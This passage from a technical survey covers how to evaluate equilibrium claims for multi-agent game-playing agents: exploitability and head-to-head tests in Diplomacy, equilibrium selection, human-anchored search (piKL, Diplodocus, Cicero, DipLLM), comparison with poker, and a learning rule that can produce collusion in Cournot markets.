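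The results also do not establish which method is least exploitable. An earlier preprint of the same paper gives the margins of the strongest four-profile attack as 34.1 points for IBR, 36.4 for FPPI-1 and 41.1 for FPPI-2, the reverse of the order in the conference version. The reported uncertainty of about one to two points reflects only the finite number of test games. The attacks used the final agent from a single training run of each method, and another run could give a different order.

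The SBR policies were less exploitable than the networks, even for IBR. This is consistent with the earlier finding that SBR's randomness protects it from exploitation.

### The effect of sampling temperature

All the Diplomacy networks were least exploitable at a temperature of 0.5. Their play was more predictable at lower temperatures and included more weak orders at higher ones. But in the matches that measured their strength, the agents played at 0.1. A low temperature can improve an agent's results against opponents who are not trying to exploit it, while making it more vulnerable to one who is.

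*PokaiTrainer* (2026) measures the same effect in competitive Pokémon battles. Each turn, its agent solves a reduced game with a limited list of actions to get a mixed policy. On a scale from −1 to 1, a best response within the reduced game gained 0.0004 against the full mixture, 0.032 when the agent sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.117 when it always played its most probable action. These figures do not account for actions missing from the list or errors in the value network, so a best response in the real game could gain more than 0.0004 against the full mixture.

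Playing more randomly can make an agent easier to exploit. *PokaiTrainer* also tested an agent based on a form of tree search that does not compute an equilibrium. Attackers beat this agent in every mode of play, and did best when it sampled from its full mixture, because the mixture gave too much weight to actions that a best response could exploit. An exploitability figure therefore applies only to the exact version of the agent tested, including its temperature and any search it does during play.

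### How a weak population can resist attack

Seven copies of a policy could follow a fixed script of orders and unite against any player who departs from it. A newcomer would then earn an equal share by following the script, but would face the other six players together if it tried anything else. Anthony and colleagues warn that such a population could do well on the few-shot test without being good at Diplomacy.

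A more powerful attacker would not necessarily reveal the script's weakness, because the script is a Nash equilibrium if its punishment works against every possible departure. But a single copy following the script among six ordinary players would have no one to help it punish them, and would probably lose badly. Low exploitability guarantees a good result against any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but with seven players it only describes what happens when the other six are copies. Measuring strength requires placing one copy among different opponents.

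### Head-to-head results

Anthony and colleagues measured the agents' strength in such matches. Each cell of the table gives one agent's average score, in per cent, against six copies of another. The preprint's figure comes first, followed by the conference version's. The sampling error is about half a percentage point.

| One agent | Six imitation | Six FPPI-1 | Six IBR | Six FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
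| Imitation | 14.1 / 14.3 | 3.0 / 3.9 | 1.9 / 2.3 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| FPPI-1 | 25.9 / 28.9 | 14.4 / 13.4 | 7.4 / 7.0 | 4.5 / 6.1 |
| IBR | 25.8 / 24.1 | 20.3 / 12.6 | 12.9 / 13.6 | 10.9 / 12.6 |
| FPPI-2 | 20.8 / 24.7 | 22.4 / 13.5 | 13.8 / 15.3 | 12.7 / 13.5 |

In the preprint, one FPPI-2 agent scored 20.8 per cent against six imitation agents, so switching to FPPI-2 is a profitable deviation and the imitation agents are not at equilibrium. One imitation agent scored 1.1 per cent against six FPPI-2 agents, so switching to imitation is not a profitable deviation from FPPI-2. This second result is a weak test of whether FPPI-2 is at equilibrium, because many better deviations are available.

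The comparison between FPPI-2 and IBR is much closer, though both versions of the paper favour FPPI-2. In the preprint, one FPPI-2 agent scored 13.8 per cent against six IBR agents, and one IBR agent scored 10.9 per cent against six FPPI-2 agents. Both scores are below an equal share of 14.3 per cent, so neither agent could profitably join a population of the other. In the conference version, FPPI-2 scored 15.3 per cent against IBR, which makes it a slightly profitable deviation.

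Other entries changed more. FPPI-2's score against six FPPI-1 agents fell from 22.4 per cent in the preprint to 13.5 per cent in the conference version. This may be partly because the six copies in the conference version always come from the same training run, which gives them an advantage from having practised together. That advantage also explains why scores on the diagonal can be below 14.3 per cent, since the single agent usually comes from another run.

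Head-to-head scores alone can make a policy look close to equilibrium when it is not. In both versions, every trained agent scored below 14.3 per cent against six FPPI-2 agents. But when Anthony and colleagues added SBR to the IBR network during play, the combined player scored about 31 per cent against them, even though it modelled its opponents incorrectly by drawing their expected orders from the IBR network.

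Gray and colleagues found something similar with their search agent. Three earlier or simpler agents each scored at most 1 per cent against six copies of it, but the one-turn response described earlier, which searches each turn for the best reply to a network that imitates human players, scored 11 per cent. That is still below an equal share, but the margin would have looked much larger if they had tested only the first three opponents.

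Results against a strong opponent can also understate an agent's weakness. An equilibrium policy, such as random play in rock-paper-scissors, does not try to exploit mistakes. In Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement learning method not designed to find equilibria. It lost 0.72 chips per game to a near-equilibrium policy, but a best response would have won more than three times as much. The agent's NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of random play.

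Scores from different Diplomacy papers are not directly comparable. For games without a winner, Gray and colleagues replace the equal split among survivors with

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2},$$

where $C_i$ is the number of supply centres that player $i$ controls. If three survivors have 16, 10 and 8 centres, this gives them 61, 24 and 15 per cent, while an equal split gives each 33 per cent. An agent that is good at surviving does better under the equal split.

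### Scores against a population

Testing an agent against a mixture of opponents gives a broader measure of strength, but the result depends on which opponents are in the mixture. All three BRPI methods quickly beat DipNet, the earlier imitation agent, and then their scores against it levelled off. Their scores against the final agents from 15 versions of BRPI, however, kept rising throughout training. A researcher who tested only against DipNet would have concluded that training stopped helping early.

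Testing against the pool of BRPI agents may overstate progress, because they all started from the same human-imitation network and learned from SBR. The conference version therefore adds a rule-based program, Albert, as an opponent. One FPPI-2 agent scored 68.7 per cent against six copies of Albert, compared with 36.3 per cent for the imitation agent, with an uncertainty of about 5 points. Albert played no part in training, so the agents had learned more than how to exploit imitation agents.

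Reversing the population test provides limited evidence about equilibrium. When one agent drawn from the pool played against six copies of the same agent, it averaged 17.2 per cent against FPPI-1, 9.8 against IBR and 8.2 against FPPI-2. A player among FPPI-1 agents would therefore have gained by switching to a random pool agent. The low scores against IBR and FPPI-2 show only that this particular deviation was unprofitable, and SBR found much better ones.

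### Games between checkpoints

Matches between checkpoints of the same run can show whether training is going in circles. Anthony and colleagues let one player choose a checkpoint for a single country and another player choose a checkpoint for the other six. They put the single agent's scores in a grid, with its checkpoints in the rows and the six copies' checkpoints in the columns, both in order of training. If training improves steadily, scores rise down the grid and fall from left to right. If IBR cycles as in rock-paper-scissors, the pattern of scores repeats every three checkpoints, and the third policy loses to the first.

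In the Diplomacy runs, nearly every checkpoint beat all its predecessors in these matches, even under IBR, where each policy learns to respond only to the one before it. Checkpoint 4 of the FPPI-2 run was a partial exception. It beat the earlier checkpoints, but later checkpoints beat it by more than they beat those earlier ones, so it had probably learned a strategy with a specific weakness.

Anthony and colleagues also studied a meta-game in which all seven players choose a checkpoint. Finding a Nash equilibrium of this game is PPAD-complete, so they approximated a **quantal response equilibrium**, in which every player uses a smooth best response to the others. They started with the earliest checkpoint and repeated the calculation as they added later ones. The newest checkpoint consistently received most of the probability. If training had been cycling, older checkpoints would have regained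 probability whenever they beat the newest one.

Steady improvement is not evidence that training has reached an equilibrium. If a new checkpoint scores more than 14.3 per cent against six copies of an old one, the old one was not at equilibrium. There is no such test of the last checkpoint, because the run ended before producing a newer one. Near an equilibrium, newer checkpoints should stop gaining against older ones, but they can also stop gaining because SBR fails to find the improvements that remain.

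A meta-game also includes only the policies that training produced. In rock-paper-scissors, a run that has reached only rock and paper appears to make perfect progress, because none of the saved policies can beat paper. The grids cover ten iterations, and the meta-game uses widely spaced checkpoints, so neither would show a cycle much longer than the run.

### When a result justifies the term "approximate equilibrium"

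If a game is small enough for exact calculation, researchers should report each player's largest gain from deviating, not just the average, and state whether they tested the product of the players' policies or their joint play. The equilibrium claim then has a definite ε, which readers can compare with the range of rewards.

In a larger game, no number of failed attacks proves that ε is small. They can support the weaker claim that attackers with a stated budget gained at most a stated amount. To make that claim informative, evaluators should use several kinds of attacker, including one that can plan over many turns, and show that these attackers find most of the known weaknesses in smaller games. Evaluators should also show that the largest gain has levelled off as the attackers receive more samples or training. The attackers must play against the policy exactly as people will use it, with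 the same temperature and search, and evaluators should repeat the test on several training runs.

To test for an approximate CCE, the program draws one past iteration at the start of each game and has all six opponents use that iteration's policies throughout. The attacker is not told which iteration was drawn. Attacking the final network does not test for a CCE, because none of the three methods' final networks reproduces the joint distribution of past play.

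The 2020 results do not support calling any of the tested Diplomacy agents an approximate Nash equilibrium. Simple one-turn attacks found deviations worth more than 25 points against every final network, and nobody has ruled out much larger gains from stronger attacks. The results also do not show how close the runs' joint play came to a CCE, or whether averaging made the agents less exploitable than IBR did.

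These results support the claim that BRPI improved the agents. The trained agents beat the imitation agents they started from, and FPPI-2 and IBR did better than FPPI-1 against the pool. Few-shot attacks also became less effective. The checkpoints showed no sign of cycling, although theory and the Blotto experiments with exact responses gave little reason to expect this from IBR.

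## Choosing among equilibria and playing with people

As the road game showed, even an exact equilibrium policy can do badly if the other players follow a different equilibrium. Suppose that in Diplomacy a German unit holds Belgium, and France and England each have a unit next to it. They can take the province if one attacks and the other supports the attack. If both attack separately, both moves fail, and if both offer support, nothing happens. France attacking with England's support is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, but two players who have learned different equilibria will keep failing to take Belgium. Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem, because their equilibria are interchangeable.

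More computing power does not solve it either. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* points out that self-play can settle on any of a huge number of conventions, while people use only a few of them. For example, an agent that learned to communicate entirely through self-play would almost certainly not speak English.

### Searching for an equilibrium on every turn

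SearchBot, the search agent of Gray and colleagues, starts from a network that imitates human players. On every turn it builds a small game from the most probable orders for each of the seven players, according to the network. It then looks for an equilibrium and plays its part in that equilibrium, assuming that everyone will follow the imitation network from the next turn on.

SearchBot finds the equilibrium by **regret matching**, which chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. Regrets of 3, 1 and −2, for example, give probabilities of ¾, ¼ and 0. Counterfactual regret minimization uses the same rule in one-shot games. With seven players and 50 actions each, an exact update would consider about 780 billion combinations. SearchBot instead samples one action for each player and compares every player's alternatives against that sample, which takes about 350 evaluations. In general,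 regret matching guarantees only that joint play approaches a CCE.

In 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot scored 26.6 per cent, with a standard error of 3.2 points. An equal share among the seven players would be 14.3 per cent. It ranked 17th among 901 players. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play against three agents, with six copies of one agent in each game and 35 games per agent. The experts averaged 39.1 per cent against the earlier imitation agent DipNet, 22.5 against the newer imitation network, and 5.7 against SearchBot. They faced SearchBot last with each country, when they had the most practice.

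If each copy of SearchBot found a different equilibrium, the copies would miscoordinate. Gray and colleagues tested for this by averaging the policies from two independent searches, and the average was about as close to equilibrium as the separate policies. But both searches used the same imitation network to propose orders and predict the rest of the game, which may have led them to the same conventions. The test also covered only one turn at a time.

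### Training without human games

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* removes the human data. Its agent, DORA, learns entirely through self-play by the method described earlier, using regret matching to approximate the equilibrium on each turn. In the two-player version of the game, trying variations on good candidate orders raised the agent's Elo rating from 927 to 1,023, compared with 956 for trying random orders.

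DORA played 26 games of the two-player version against leading human players. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, which is considered the harder side. After a statistical correction for luck, its average score was 78 per cent. The seven-player results were very different. The table shows the average score, in per cent, of one agent against six copies of another. The "human start" agent uses DORA's method but starts from networks trained on human games and always takes its candidate orders from the human-imitation network during training.

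| One agent | Six DipNet | Six SearchBot | Six DORA | Six human start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human start | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

One DORA agent scored 2.2 per cent against six human-start agents, and one human-start agent scored 3.2 per cent against six DORA agents. Each did badly when it was alone among players with different conventions, which a difference in strength cannot explain. In a two-player zero-sum game, two policies cannot both lose to each other, because one's loss is the other's gain.

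This can happen without human data. Two DORA agents trained by the same method but with different random seeds scored only 7.5 and 3.2 per cent when each played against six copies of the other. These results are consistent with each run approaching a different equilibrium but, as with the BRPI agents, low scores by outsiders do not prove that any run reached one.

### Anchoring the search to human play

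Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, keep the search close to human conventions by changing what each player maximises. Let $h_i$ be a network's imitation of human play, which they call the anchor policy. Player $i$ now maximises

$$\tilde r_i(\pi)=r_i(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,h_i),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,h_i)=\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{h_i(a)}.$$

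The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the player copies the anchor exactly and grows as the two policies move apart. A larger λ makes the player imitate people more and pursue reward less. The method is called piKL.

The road game shows the effect with two actions. Suppose people go left with probability $h$, and a driver who goes left with probability $p$ expects a reward of $Q_L$ from left and $Q_R$ from right. The driver maximises

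$$pQ_L+(1-p)Q_R-\lambda\Big[p\log\frac{p}{h}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-h}\Big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{h}{1-h}\,\exp\Big(\frac{Q_L-Q_R}{\lambda}\Big).$$

The driver starts from the odds that people go left or right and adjusts them according to the difference in expected reward. Suppose people go left 90 per cent of the time, but this driver expects the other driver to go right with probability 0.55. Going right then earns 0.1 more on average than going left.

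| λ | Probability of going left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 |

With λ = 0.1, a small advantage does not overcome a strong human habit. With λ = 0.01, it does.

If both drivers use the same anchor and respond to each other, the expected advantage of going left is $2p-1$, so an equilibrium must satisfy $p/(1-p)=9\exp((2p-1)/\lambda)$. With λ = 0.3, the only solution is about 0.996, so both drivers almost always go left and "both go right" is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again below about λ = 0.18. A weak anchor therefore does not remove the wrong convention, but it can still help by starting the search closer to the human one.

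The search itself is closely related to stochastic fictitious play. In round $t$, each player uses

$$\pi_i^t(a)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a)+\lambda\log h_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}+\lambda}\Big),$$

where $Q_i^{t-1}(a)$ is the average reward that action $a$ would have earned so far, and κ shrinks as the search continues. If λ is zero, this is a smooth best response with less and less smoothing. If κ is zero too, it is ordinary FP. The entropy bonus in stochastic FP pulls every player towards choosing at random, and the anchor pulls them towards human play instead.

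Jacob and colleagues prove that a player's regret per round, measured with the anchored reward, tends to zero in any game with any number of players. They also prove that in two-player zero-sum games the average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, with an error proportional to λ, but they do not prove this convergence for Diplomacy.

In their Diplomacy experiments, search with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network but scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, search scored about 5 per cent more than search without an anchor and predicted human orders more accurately. When all seven players came from a pool of eight agents, anchored search averaged 32.9 per cent, compared with 31.3 for regret matching. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so this is only weak evidence that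 the anchor helps in such a pool.

### Training with the anchor

Anchoring the search on each turn leaves the value network unchanged. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* therefore uses anchored search throughout self-play. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, learns how good a position is when strong players with a fairly human style continue from it.

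Human players vary, so the search draws each player's λ at random from a set of values. A player with a high λ plays much like the imitation network, while one with a low λ pursues reward more freely. Diplodocus assumes this mixture when it predicts the other players, but normally chooses its own orders with a low λ of 0.0001. Its play is therefore close to a best response to a population of human-like players.

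An obvious alternative is to train a best response to the imitation network alone. The paper tested this with an agent called BRBot (different from Gray and colleagues' one-turn agent of the same name). But the imitation network makes more serious mistakes than people do, so a best response to it may rely on mistakes that people rarely make.

The agents then played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the range of λ used in training. The last column ranks the 43 people and agents who played at least five games.

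| Agent | Games | Average score (%) | Standard error | Elo rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27 | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23 | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13 | 3 | 32 |

The human who ranked second averaged 25 per cent over 13 games. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even BRBot, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than those margins. DORA's result is close to an equal share. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

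Three expert players also judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent had made them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Matches in a pool of agents help separate the anchor's effect from the effect of human data in general. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent. An agent that started from human-imitation networks but trained without an anchor scored 15 per cent, and one that also kept human candidate orders during training scored 20 per cent. These agents all used the same network architecture. The unanchored agents predicted human moves less accurately as training went on, so starting from human play was not enough to preserve human conventions. The final FPPI-2 agent of Anthony and colleagues scored 9 per cent, but it used an older network.

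The same approach works in Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) models players of different skill with a range of λ values and trains a partner for them. The anchor stays the original imitation of human play, because an anchor that changed during training could drift from human conventions.

### Agents built on language models

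In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private between turns, so an agent also has to communicate in the language people use. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Cicero, which combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero infers the other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages, plans its moves with a form of piKL, and writes messages that support its plans. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

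In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) returned to the version of Diplomacy without talking. Their agent is a language model that reads a written description of the board and chooses orders for one unit at a time, given the orders it has already chosen. Each unit has about 26 possible orders, so choosing unit by unit avoids a single choice among an astronomical number of combinations. They fine-tuned the model on games played by DipNet, weighting each order by its value in a piKL search.

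The target policy for a complete set of orders $a$ is

$$\pi_i^*(a\mid s)\propto h_i(a\mid s)^{\beta}\,\exp\big(Q_i(s,a)\big),$$

where β controls the pull towards human play. Xu and colleagues prove that choosing orders one by one can reproduce this policy exactly. They call it an equilibrium policy, but their proof that repeated updates lead to an approximate Nash equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games. For Diplomacy, they rely on earlier experience that methods from such games often work with more players.

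The agent scored 23.0 per cent in a mixed population where no agent searched during play, compared with 20.8 for Cicero, and by the paper's estimate it needed only 1.5 per cent as much training data. It also won more than an equal share of games against six copies of Cicero that did search. The direct evidence about equilibrium is limited to an opening position, where fine-tuning moved the model's probabilities closer to those of the piKL search. That search is not guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium in Diplomacy.

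*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) classifies the tactics in language models' messages, compares them with the tactics people use, and examines which ones are associated with success. A negotiator can succeed while playing far from any equilibrium, because success depends on who the other players are.

### Why multi-player poker was easier

Six-player poker has no equilibrium guarantee either, yet self-play without human data produced Pluribus, an agent that beat professionals. Pluribus does not adapt its strategy to its opponents (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). Like SearchBot, it approximates equilibria by minimising regret.

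Pluribus won both kinds of match described by Carnegie Mellon University, where the work took place. In one, it played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals drawn from a pool of 13. In the other, two leading professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Ferguson lost 0.025 big blinds per hand, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*.

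DORA, by contrast, did well only when it supplied six of the seven players. One likely reason for the difference is that poker requires much less cooperation, and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* calls six-player poker "highly adversarial". A poker player can bet well without anyone else matching their move, and the rules forbid players from working together. In Diplomacy, a support order is useless unless it exactly matches another player's move.

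Many poker hands are also left with only two players after the others fold, so the rest of the hand resembles a two-player zero-sum game. These explanations are plausible, but neither is a theorem we could use to predict which multi-player games are safe for self-play.

### Letting the learning rule choose

Anchoring uses human data to choose an equilibrium. The learning rule can also make the choice. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, extend the belief tests described earlier to Markov games. Each player starts with a belief about the others' policies and plays a smooth best response to it. Learning then proceeds in long periods called epochs:

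1. Everyone keeps their policy fixed for the whole epoch and observes the others' actions, possibly with noise.
2. At the end, some players, chosen at random, test whether their beliefs fit what they observed.
3. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but sometimes draws a new one anyway.
4. Everyone plays a smooth best response to their current belief in the next epoch.

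The selection happens in the third step. A player whose belief passes the test still replaces it with probability

$$\xi^{f_i(V_i)},$$

where ξ is a small number, $V_i$ is what the player expects to earn, and $f_i$ is an increasing function. Players who expect to earn more therefore explore less. If ξ = 0.01 and $f_i(V)=V$, a player who expects 1 explores with probability 0.01, and one who expects ½ explores with probability 0.1. In the road game, drivers who toss coins would thus abandon their equilibrium more readily than drivers who have agreed on a side.

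The player with the lowest transformed value $f_i(V_i)$ is the most likely to disrupt an equilibrium. Wang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, play spends nearly all its time at approximate equilibria that make this lowest value as high as possible. If $f_i(V)=V$ for every player, these are the equilibria in which the worst-off player does best. For example, if one equilibrium gives two players values of 0.9 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.4, the rule selects the second, although its total is lower. A designer can also favour a particular player by choosing a function $f_i$ that makes that player explore more.

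This does not solve the problem of playing with strangers. "Both go left" and "both go right" are equally good for the worst-off driver, so the rule does not choose between them, and two groups that learn separately can still follow different conventions when they meet.

An equilibrium that is good for every player can be bad for people outside the game. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If each produces 3 units instead, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18.

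In a single round, a firm could gain by deviating from the second arrangement, since producing 4 units while the other firm produces 3 earns it 20. But if the firms meet repeatedly, they can respond to a deviation by producing 4 units each for the next two rounds. The deviator gains 2 now and then loses 2 in each of those rounds, so deviating is unprofitable if the firm values future profits enough (with a discount factor above about 0.62). Producing 3 units each is then also an equilibrium, and Wang and Wu's rule ranks it above producing 4 units each every round because both firms earn more.

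Every outcome the rule selects in the long run provably gives even the least profitable firm more than the competitive benchmark, the lowest profit any firm earns at the one-round equilibrium. The result requires patient firms, sufficiently long memories, accurate observation of output, suitable learning settings, and some combination of outputs that earns every firm more than it earns at that equilibrium. If the firms have identical costs, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the best they could achieve by all producing the same amount. The rule contains no instruction to maximise joint profit. Buyers pay for the collusion, but they are not players, so their losses do not affect which outcomes are selected.

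Longer memory can strengthen collusion. A firm that remembers more rounds can still follow any rule that uses only the most recent ones, so extra memory never lowers the minimum profit the firms expect at the selected outcomes. Actual profits follow the same pattern, apart from a small error due to imperfect beliefs.

The method is still far from practical in large games. Players must know the rewards and transition probabilities and coordinate their epochs. In the repeated-game version, they must also restart the game to collect data. Each belief must specify what the others will do after every remembered history. If two firms can each produce 0 to 6 units and observe output perfectly, there are 2,451 possible histories when they remember two rounds and about $8\times10^{16}$ when they remember ten.
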